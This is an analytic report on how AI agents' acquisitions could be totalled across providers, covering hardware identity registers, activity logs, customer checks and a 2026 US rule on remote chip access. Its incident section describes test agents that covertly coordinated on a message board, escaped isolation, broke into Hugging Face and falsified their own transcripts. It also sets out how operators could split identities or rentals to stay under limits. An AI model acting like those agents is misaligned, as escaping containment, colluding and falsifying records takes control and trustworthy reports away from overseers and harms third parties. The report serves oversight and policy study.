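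The rule also explains why Drake insists on a single global namespace. With two independent registers, the same chip could obtain one identity from each. Registrars can compete, but they must all check fingerprints against the same list. Drake accepts that this concentrates power in whoever keeps the list, and proposes holding backup copies in escrow so that another organisation can take over. A separate problem is that governments may not accept a common register.

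The limit may be weaker than it sounds. In the earlier example, an operator's 400 agents spend $55,000. If that is its monthly bill, and providers pool their records and flag any identity that spends more than $1,000 in a month, the operator can avoid the flag by splitting its spending evenly across 55 identities. Software identities would cost it nothing. If a security token costs $50, hardware identities would cost it $2,750, or 5% of one month's spending. The operator can reuse the tokens each month, so over a year the cost falls to about 0.4% of its spending. A company with 500 office computers may not need to buy anything, because each computer with an accepted TPM already provides one identity.

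Hardware anchoring works better against schemes that need huge numbers of identities. A hundred thousand identities would require a hundred thousand chips or tokens. A runaway process cannot manufacture those, but it could take over computers that already have them and use their keys. Drake is content if each identity costs something to get and its holder can be held accountable for how it is used. He does not promise a strict number of identities per device.

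#### Virtual machines

Agents on rented servers mostly run in virtual machines, which share a physical computer with other customers' virtual machines. A cloud company can supply each virtual machine with a virtual TPM, but virtual TPMs are software, so the company can create as many as it wants. Drake forbids registrars to put such agents in the sovereign tier. The physical computer underneath normally supports only one sovereign identity, however many agents it runs.

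A provider that accepted only the two highest tiers would therefore turn away much ordinary agent business. If it also accepted the virtual tier, it would depend on the cloud company to limit the number of identities per customer. Cloud companies could do this if they checked who their customers were, but the limit would then depend on that check rather than on the chip.

The enclave tier can be weaker still, because some devices can't prove to an outsider that a key sits in a protected area. Drake lets registrars accept the user's claim that it does and confirm later only that the same key is still in use. His trial system enrols Apple devices this way. An ordinary software key could pass the same check, and he warns providers not to treat the tier alone as proof that nobody can copy the key.

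#### Many agents behind one identity

One identity can also stand for many agents. A computer with a TPM may run 400 agents, all of which can sign with the same key. If they work for one principal, the shared key does not distort a total of money or computing power, and the analyst does not have to link the agents. But it makes a count of agents wrong, because the 400 appear as one.

The problem is worse when the agents work for different principals. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that an agent may act for many users at once. If a deployer signs every customer's orders with its own key, a provider may flag the deployer for the combined total of a thousand small customers but miss a large customer that spreads its orders over ten deployers.

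People can also sell or rent out their identities. Whoever holds the device can sign, so an operator could rent enrolled tokens from strangers and buy under their names. A seller who is being paid for the identity has an incentive to leave it open, whereas an honest seller would close it before handing over the device, and the chip could then never support another identity.

#### Dishonest registrars

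The hardware tiers are only as reliable as the registrars, the companies that enrol agents. A corrupt registrar could invent fingerprints and label software keys as physical chips. The central list would detect a duplicate fingerprint but not an invented one, and Drake concedes that the list does not limit the damage a dishonest registrar can do. He relies instead on accreditation and audits, and expects providers to consider a registrar's record and jurisdiction when they decide which credentials to trust. An analyst should also consider these, and be suspicious of a sudden run of new sovereign identities from one registrar.

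#### Tying identities to people and companies

A chip's fingerprint does not reveal who owns it. Drake keeps operators' contact details out of the central register, though registrars may collect them. The 55 tokens in the example would therefore produce 55 totals of $1,000, each attached to a permanent, well-verified identity, with nothing to link them.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues address this more directly by proposing *identity binding*, which involves authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to number plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private, releasing it only to authorised parties or confirming only that a real person is responsible. With binding, the operator could still have 55 identities, but all of them would lead to the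 same company.

Identity binding also has gaps. A service that already checks its users, such as a bank, can attribute an agent's actions to the user, but many other services know their users only by a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues note that no comparable system exists for dealings between agents. Others can also strip metadata from an agent's output and sometimes remove watermarks. And an operator can create companies or borrow other people's names, which takes more effort than generating keys but is fairly common. Identity binding therefore works best together with hardware anchoring, because a borrowed name is less useful if each name also needs its own device. Even with both methods, identifiers still have to be matched to their real owners.

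### How far the schemes have got

Drake's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not formally backed it. Drake submitted the October 2026 version as an individual and asks for experimental status rather than a place on the standards track. The draft expires on 30 April 2027 unless he renews it. The authority that would govern the register does not exist yet. Drake runs 1id.com, the registrar in the trial system, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

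The trial is in beta and lacks some of its more important parts. It has enrolled agents in all five tiers, and its registrar issues tokens that work only with a signature from the matching key. The register can create and check identities but cannot yet process the other changes that Drake specifies. The enrolment procedure that makes a chip re-derive its key exists only as a proof of concept, tested on four TPMs, and the registrar still uses an older method.

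NIST is at an earlier stage but has more influence. In a concept paper published in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), its cybersecurity centre asks how organisations might identify agents, how AI agents differ from other software agents and which standards would need to change. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* (2026) reports that the proposed project covers agents that use tools to take actions and excludes standalone language models. The paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). In the same article, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, says standards are normally much more mature when his centre begins this kind of work. Most respondents who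 took a side wanted to adapt existing standards rather than replace them.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, told NIST something similar in reply to a separate request. It said that agents and their users expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. The group's work on threats focuses on that mismatch.

On 27 October 2026, NIST followed the concept paper with ten principles, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) and summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Under these principles, every agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the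 stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter.

Of these principles, traceability to whoever launched the agent is the most useful for adding up what agents acquire across providers. But a company could probably achieve it with names that work only in its own systems. Those names would help the company audit its agents, but would give outside providers no shared identifier to match. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. The principles will guide a series of demonstrations and then a practice guide with example systems. They are advisory and do not require providers to demand identifiers.

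Chan and colleagues observe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, so they also need wide adoption. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments in the meantime. Services could, for example, slow down financial transactions by agents without IDs, but should still give those agents access. This would encourage honest operators to identify their agents, but would do little to stop an operator with 400 unidentified agents, which could together buy a lot even if each bought slowly.

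## What activity logs record and whether they can be joined

An identifier helps analysts add up what an agent has acquired only if somebody records it with each acquisition. Activity logs do this, but information can go missing at any stage between the agent's action and an analyst's lookup.

### From an action to a query

Suppose the translation firm's agent rents a server from cloud company A for $3. The rental is an *event*. The firm's software writes a *record* of it, with the time, the text of the order and A's reply. The software may also send A a reference number with the order so that the two companies can match their records. The firm keeps the record in *storage* for a set *retention* period, then deletes it. During that period, an analyst can *query* the storage for, say, every server the firm rented in June.

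OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for what developers should record about generative AI. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes these conventions in connection with a system of IT-support agents at IBM. Each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a *span*, or timed step, and the spans of one job form a *trace*. Token use and duration also become *metrics*, running figures that software can add up without opening any trace.

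The firm's job might produce these spans:

| Span | Started by | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: translate 500 descriptions | The firm's software | Agent's name, start and end |
| Model call | Translation agent | Model, 2,000 tokens in, 300 out, 4 seconds |
| Tool call: rent server | Translation agent | Tool's name, success or failure, 2 seconds |
| Agent: check safety warnings | Translation agent | Sub-agent's name, start and end |
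| Model call | Sub-agent | Model, 900 tokens in, 50 out, 1 second |

Every span carries the trace's ID, its own ID and the ID of the span that started it. Software can rebuild the whole tree from these IDs, including which agent started which sub-agent, as long as both report to the same system.

The metrics cover tokens and time, but not money or chips. A rented server appears only as a tool call, and its size and price are in the text of the order and the reply. Many firms don't store that text because it may contain customers' data, and some contracts forbid the provider to keep it. A log that follows the conventions can therefore lack the server's size and price, which an analyst needs.

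Retention causes a similar problem. Traces take up a lot of space, so operators often keep only a sample. One of the IBM agents recommends which traces to discard to reduce storage costs. A sample is good enough for finding slow steps, but it makes totals unreliable. If the firm keeps one trace in ten and multiplies by ten, a single $30,000 purchase will count as either $300,000 or nothing. An operator that wants usable totals has to keep the record of every acquisition, even if it discards the rest of the trace.

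### Where a trace breaks

The calling program has to pass on the *trace context*, mainly the trace's ID and the ID of the calling span, so that the receiving program can file its own spans under the same trace. A World Wide Web Consortium standard puts this context in a header of the web request.

Joining logs often fails even inside one company. The agents Siddharth and colleagues describe each write their own log, so following a request from one agent to the next means joining the logs afterwards. Including the trace context in each message between agents would connect the logs directly.

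Timeouts and retries can also leave a trace incomplete. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes a prototype built at Apple that monitors agents handling online orders and blocks actions that break a rule. Over 48 hours and 12,000 traces, the prototype failed to stop about 37 violations. In about nine of those, the record of which agent had delegated to which was incomplete because an agent had timed out or retried.

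A trace will almost certainly break when a request passes from one company to another. Cloud A doesn't know the firm and has little reason to use its trace context, so it may ignore the header or start a new trace. Even if Cloud A keeps the firm's trace ID, it stores its spans in its own system, which the firm cannot search. The firm's trace ends with a successful call to a tool called "rent server", and Cloud A's begins with an order from an account number.

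The two companies can fix this with little work. Cloud companies commonly return a request number with each reply, and if the firm stores it, either company can later find the other's record of the same rental. Otherwise, an analyst has to match records by account, amount and time, which works for a $4,817 order but not for one of several hundred identical $3 orders placed in the same minute.

A trace ID cannot replace an identifier that leads to the principal. The operator of the 400 agents in the earlier example would start a new trace for each job and have thousands of unrelated trace IDs by the end of the month. The caller also chooses the trace ID, so a dishonest operator can send a new one with every request.

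### Two logs of the same purchase

| | The translation firm's log | Cloud A's log |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The agent, its parent and perhaps the retailer | The paying account, the credential and the network address |
| Why | The task, and the model's reasoning if the firm stores it | Nothing |
| What | The order as the agent's software recorded it | The order as it arrived |
| Result | A's reply, or a timeout | What A supplied and when |
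| Afterwards | Nothing, unless the agent checks again | How long the server ran and what it cost |

Cloud A's log is better evidence than the firm's trace of how much the agent rented. If the agent finishes its job and nobody switches off the server, the firm's trace ends, but A's log still shows the continuing rental. A also has a commercial reason to record everything it can charge for, whereas a firm with something to hide would prefer to record less.

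The firm's log is better evidence of who the server was for, because A knows only the firm. To get the retailer's total, an analyst therefore has to join A's data on quantity, record by record, with the firm's data on who each server was for.

### Showing that nobody has changed a log

A company can edit its own log. *Tamper evidence* makes such edits visible, usually with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that changes completely if one character of the text changes. In a *hash chain*, each record includes the hash of the record before it. If somebody alters record 500, the hash stored in record 501 no longer matches it.

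The owner of the log can change an entry and hide the change by recalculating every later hash, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A hash chain is therefore only useful if someone outside the company already holds a recent hash. Append-only public logs provide this outside record, and the web already uses them for the certificates that prove a website's identity, so that anyone can look for certificates issued by mistake or fraud.

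These public logs arrange their hashes in a *Merkle tree*. Each log hashes its records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the *root*, represents all of them. In a log of a million records, someone with the root needs only about 20 other hashes to check that a particular record is included. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged. A cloud company could publish a root every hour and keep the records themselves private. Outsiders would have to compare the roots they received, because a dishonest company could show different versions of its log to different people.

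None of this proves that the log is complete or accurate. If the firm's software never recorded a rental, there is no record to hash, and every check succeeds. The checks also succeed if a record was false when the software wrote it.

Pathak and Jain tried to detect missing records as well as altered ones. In their prototype, agents sign each record, and a Merkle tree protects the stored log. A statistical model learns the sequences of records that each type of agent normally produces and flags unlikely ones. It caught 92.3% of omissions. A simpler test that only counted records caught 71%, because honest agents also work in bursts. The 7.7% it missed came from agents retrying or falling back on other methods in patterns the model hadn't learned. When the prototype blocked risky operations with missing records, the system's availability under attack fell by 11.5%.

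These results would be difficult to repeat between companies. The model trained on 12 hours of normal activity by known agents, and a cloud company has no such history for a stranger's agents. An operator that logs nothing for some of its agents also produces no unusual sequence for the model to detect. Comparing logs from both sides of a sale is a better test. If A sold the firm 300 servers and the firm's log shows 280, 20 records are missing, even if the log's hashes are valid.

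### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym, in an environment designed to keep them off the open internet. Agents that should have been isolated from one another left messages in an internal store of software packages. They then got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

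OpenAI ran all of these agents and held most of the records, so this was an easier case than a fleet spread across many deployers. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote this separate account after six days on OpenAI's premises.

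#### How the investigators counted the agents

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. The board's part of the package store held about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million began with the two letters agents used to mark messages, and most of those were fragments of files. When reassembled, they made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

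The figure of about 1,200 agents on the board comes from OpenAI's search of its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address followed by the two letters. The search found 1,196 transcripts. An internal research model produced 1,074 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, produced 122. The investigators counted transcripts instead of names because the agents signed their messages with names they had made up.

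The figure of about 700 participants in the attack is less certain. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and pick out agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack. This required judgement, and similar searches proved unreliable. One search for agents that had tampered with their transcripts missed a case the investigators already knew about. Estimates of the share of agents interested in tampering ranged from 20% to about 50%, depending on how strictly the model applied the definition.

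#### How they tested for missing records

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied the larger set.

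In the final test, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the activity. Some transcripts stopped early, and part of an agent's record disappeared when its working environment was reset.

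The same method could estimate the *coverage* of a cross-provider total, meaning the share of all relevant acquisitions that the records capture. An analyst would randomly sample sales from a cloud company's ledger and check how many appear in the deployers' logs. The test works only if the two sets of records are independent, and it cannot find activity that is missing from both. Wijk and colleagues sampled one message board, and agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less. With a sample of 100, even if 99 messages lead to an agent in the set, the true share could be as low as about 95%.

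The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only an approximate start and end, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were accurate enough for a history of the week, but enforcing an hourly spending limit would require better records.

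#### False records

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false results. Some agents had interfered with the software that ran their commands, so the transcript showed a different result from the real one or a command that never ran. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding, because they regarded their transcripts as the real ones. OpenAI may mean only that no agent changed a log after the software had written it, and the investigators found no successful case of that either. But an unchanged log can still contain false results. A hash chain would not have exposed these, because they were already false when they entered the log. An independent record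 from the machine that ran the command could have exposed them.

#### Detection and attribution

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After the package store fails under heavy use, responders find that agents have taken control of it, and they take it offline |
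| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | Another security alert at OpenAI leads to an ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations |

The alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in came eight days after it began, and OpenAI attributed the break-in a day later. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had left in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

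The credentials, the account and the server name could be used to link the records, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records, they saw the connection in less than a day. They could have compared them sooner, since OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The earlier alerts suggest that more logging would not have been enough. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

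An Australian Medicare portal was accessed in June 2026, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. A delay that long makes log retention periods important. If a website keeps its logs for 30 days, its records of a June visit are gone by the end of July, so nobody can match them with a deployer's log in August.

#### What remained uncertain

The logs on each side supported different accounts of why the agents attacked. Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents opened and copied, but not why. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, says the agents were looking for test answers in its datasets, and OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

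The message board's records may also not have been intact. Agents had gained administrator access to the package store by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from those last days. OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period ending 13 July, which also excluded later break-ins to its own systems. The investigators did not check OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from theirs, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

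### What logging costs

Pathak and Jain estimate that their prototype would cost about $180 a month on Amazon's cloud for five agents and $720 for 50. The cost per agent falls from $36 to about $14 because part of the system is a fixed expense. Extrapolating from these two figures, which is a long way to stretch them, the 400 agents in the earlier example would cost about $4,900 a month, or 9% of a $55,000 monthly bill. The price also covers checking every action against 25 rules and blocking violations, which an operator that only wanted totals would not need.

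The prototype adds little delay, although the paper's claim that it stays below 200 milliseconds at 50 agents holds only for the median.

| Agents | Median delay | Slowest 1% take more than | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 ms | 127 ms | Live agents |
| 25 | 95 ms | 178 ms | Synthetic load |
| 50 | 131 ms | 224 ms | Synthetic load |

The synthetic tests generated records at the rate that real agents would, but without running any language models. Elsewhere, the paper gives the live system's median as 127 milliseconds, which does not match the table. Pathak and Jain describe their evaluation as a proof of concept and leave deployments of 50 or more real agents to future work. A delay of a fifth of a second does not affect a monthly total, and matters only if the system must approve each purchase before it goes through.

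Reading logs can cost far more than keeping them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was involved in the incident, to read most of the material. They found mistakes in its work and expect that others remain.

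Most of that money went on working out what the agents were doing and why. Adding up acquisitions costs much less if each purchase already has a minimum record, because an ordinary database can sum those records without anyone reading a transcript.

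## Customer checks at cloud and model API providers

A cloud company's log can show exactly how much an account rented, but not who is behind the account. A *customer check*, known in law as know-your-customer or KYC, is meant to find out. It could also record an identifier that links a company's accounts across providers, such as its tax number, which is the same at every provider. Ordinary bills lack such an identifier because each provider issues its own account numbers.

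### The steps of a customer check

Banks have long made such checks, and Egan and Heim adapted the banks' procedure for companies that rent out computing power. Suppose the translation firm from the earlier example wants to rent many chips from cloud company A.

1. A identifies the firm. It asks for the legal name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and a unique number such as a tax number, and compares the answers with government registers.
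2. A finds out who owns or controls the firm. US rules define a *beneficial owner* as a person who exercises substantial control over a company or controls at least 25% of it. A records each owner's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number.
3. A assesses the risk. It looks for the firm and its owners on sanctions lists, asks what the chips are for and whether the firm will sublet them, and considers warning signs such as unexplained funding.
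4. A monitors the account for changes, such as an order too large for the project the firm described.
5. A reports the firm to the government if it fits an official high-risk profile. In any case, A keeps a record of what it supplied or refused.

The second step is often the hardest. If five people each own 20% of the firm, none reaches 25%, so A has to judge who controls it. Shell companies can also hide the owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

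These checks identify people and companies, not agents. Egan and Heim mention agents only in a footnote, where they imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more computing power to copy itself. They want providers to verify that anyone renting computing power is a legitimate legal entity. Such a model could not pass this check honestly, though it might use a stolen identity or an existing account.

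### Egan and Heim's scheme for compute providers

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. They proposed a full check for customers above a threshold of total operations (FLOP), set at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. The check would have applied to only a few customers of the largest cloud companies, because training GPT-4 cost $50 million by an estimate they cite.

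They admit that nobody knows a customer's total in advance, because it grows as the customer uses the chips. They propose that the provider keep a running count of chip-hours and send warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches 100% without completing the check would lose access. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers would be far below the threshold or well above it, and anyone who needs thousands of chips usually has to reserve them and negotiate with the sales team.

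That expectation fits training new models better than running agents. Training works best on chips with fast connections between them, so developers want one large cluster. Agents can mostly work independently, on whatever servers are available. If the operator of the 400 agents spends $45,000 a month at cloud A, reaching $50 million will take about 93 years.

They also admit that the provider can't see what the chips are doing. Privacy and confidentiality terms in cloud contracts forbid the provider to look, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. The provider knows the type and number of chips, how they are connected and how long the customer uses them. These details may help distinguish training a model from running one, but the customer's stated purpose is difficult to verify.

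This second limit matters less for adding up acquisitions, because the analyst needs a verified name and a quantity, and the provider has both without seeing the workload. The harder problem is that each running count covers only one provider. A customer that uses 45% of the threshold at each of three providers has used 135% in total, but none of the three has sent even the first warning. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, although US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

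### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government had already begun work on a simpler check that would cover more customers. In January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make infrastructure providers, which rent out servers and storage, verify who opens accounts with them. The order was meant to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. Egan and Heim suggested combining this check with their scheme, so that every customer would face a simple identity check and only the largest would face the full one.

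The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024. It would have required US infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to collect and verify the names, addresses and payment details of foreign customers, and to identify the beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. Critics objected to the loss of privacy, among other things.

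The proposal apparently never became a final rule. Commerce had not finished it when the administration changed in January 2025, and Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the requirement to report AI training. He did not revoke the 2021 order at the same time, but that order only directs Commerce to write rules and does not itself require cloud companies to check their customers.

Customer checks have since entered US policy through export controls. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau, including a requirement that the recipient use rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A much wider rule followed in November.

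### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026. The rule took effect at once, while BIS was still collecting comments. Until then, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but seemed free to rent them in other countries. BIS had advised since 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

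The new rule requires a company to get a licence to export advanced chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. It applies if the company knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and the two dozen or so countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

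The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer. A data centre in Norway that bought its chips lawfully may therefore need a licence when it accepts a new customer, even if the chips stay where they are.

The rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States because, as National Law Review (2026) points out, chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that rented 5,000 chips in Virginia would not trigger the new control.

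#### The trigger in chips

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a customer crosses it with its 758th H100.

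Fewer chips are needed to cross the threshold if they are newer. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 223 of its B300s are enough. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally repealed, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

The 2026 threshold applies to the computing capacity a customer has at one time, whereas Egan and Heim's 2023 threshold applies to the total computation a customer uses over time. A customer with 757 H100s is just below the 2026 threshold. In a year at full speed, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. A customer could therefore reach the 2023 threshold without crossing the 2026 one, although it would probably need two years or more because chips rarely run at full speed.

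#### Which capacity counts together

Capacity at several sites counts together if the sites are "linked data centers", a term that covers facilities whose network connections let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The connections can be digital or physical, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several sites in the same cloud.

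Two rival cloud companies with the same customer do not fit that description. The threshold applies to access through one data centre or through linked ones, so capacity from unrelated operators does not seem to be added together. If so, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,000 chips with about 111 million TPP. That is more than nine times the threshold, yet none of the operators would need a licence under the new control. This is an inference from the definition, and BIS could close the gap in guidance or a revised rule.

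A customer might also use its own software to connect its servers at different operators. BIS could then argue that the sites were linked, but the operators might not know about the connection.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule does not settle whether access must be combined when several restricted companies use the same data centre. Three unrelated Chinese companies with 300 H100s each would have 4.7 million TPP individually, which is under the threshold, but 14.2 million together, which is over it. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten advises operators to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group across linked sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recommend measuring it across all customers.

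The table shows how the rule would treat a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, in different ways.

| Arrangement | Amount that counts | Does it cross the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| All in one foreign data centre | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Half in each of two linked foreign data centres | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Half from each of two unrelated foreign operators | 7.9 million at each | Apparently not |
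| Half through the company and half through its subsidiary, in one foreign data centre | 7.9 or 15.8 million | Unclear, because the rule does not settle whether to combine separate customers |
| All in a US data centre | None | No |

An older control, from 2023, limits splitting to some extent by requiring a licence for chips exported "for an entity" from a restricted country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now says this has always included cases where such a company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. If each of the ten operators had only 1,000 chips, the company would be using 70% of each data centre, and the older control could apply to all ten. Splitting therefore works best at large data centres, where 700 chips are a small share. It also suits agents better than training, because agents seldom need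 fast connections between sites.

BIS can also tell individual companies that they need a licence for particular items or destinations, and it threatens sanctions against people who help others evade the rule. BIS would have to find out about splitting before it could use these powers against it, but each operator knows only its own part.

#### Parent companies and customers' customers

The rule extends beyond the company named on the contract in two ways. First, it takes the ultimate parent into account, so computing power rented by a Singapore company that belongs to a Chinese group counts as supplied to a restricted company. According to the preamble, this is meant to prevent avoidance through corporate restructurings and spin-offs.

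The data centre has to look beyond a customer's parent and should establish whether restricted persons have direct or indirect "ownership or control" of the customer. Holland & Knight think BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control without ownership. A data centre may therefore have to record a Chinese investor's large minority stake in a customer without being sure whether that customer's chips count towards the threshold.

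The second direction is down, to the customer's own customers. According to the preamble, the rule covers a data centre that knowingly rents computing power to an unrestricted company if that company trains AI models for a restricted one, takes part in the training or provides models to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect that data centres may have to change their contracts to get information about these activities, and that their customers may have to do the same with their own customers.

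This means the rule can cover model API providers that rent chips abroad. Suppose provider B runs its model on 2,000 H100s in Norway and sells access to thousands of businesses, one of which is Chinese. It is unclear how much of B's capacity should count as supplied to that business. Counting all the chips that run the model would put the data centre far over the threshold, even if the Chinese business sent only a few requests a day. Counting by share of use would require B's token records, which the data centre doesn't have.

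#### Missing information, deadlines and reports

A chip supplier that wants to show it did not know about a prohibited use must collect information on the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule treats this as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that an unresolved warning sign creates a presumption that the supplier knew of the prohibited use.

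Missing records count as zero in a sum, but under this rule a licence is more likely to be needed if the data centre doesn't answer. This works because the supplier has something the data centre wants. A data centre that already has all the chips it needs has less reason to answer, although the rule still applies to its own conduct.

Data centres that already served restricted companies on a large scale have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define the "significant volume" of computing power that counts as large scale, but the law firm WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

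Under a separate provision of the rule, advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. A supplier that uses this exemption must report each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

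These reports contain most of the fields in the minimum record, and the names of ultimate parent companies would make it easier to group the shipments. But they cover only chip shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries, and they leave out rentals. BIS could use them to estimate how much hardware an American cloud company has in Malaysia, but not how much any of its customers rents.

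The rule requires a report of the computing power supplied to a customer only under one exemption. This exemption lets a data centre exceed the threshold if a restricted company uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop. The report must give the company's name, the aggregate TPP it receives and the checks done to support the claimed use, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A similar report for every large customer would give an analyst nearly everything they need from a compute provider.

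#### What the rule does not count

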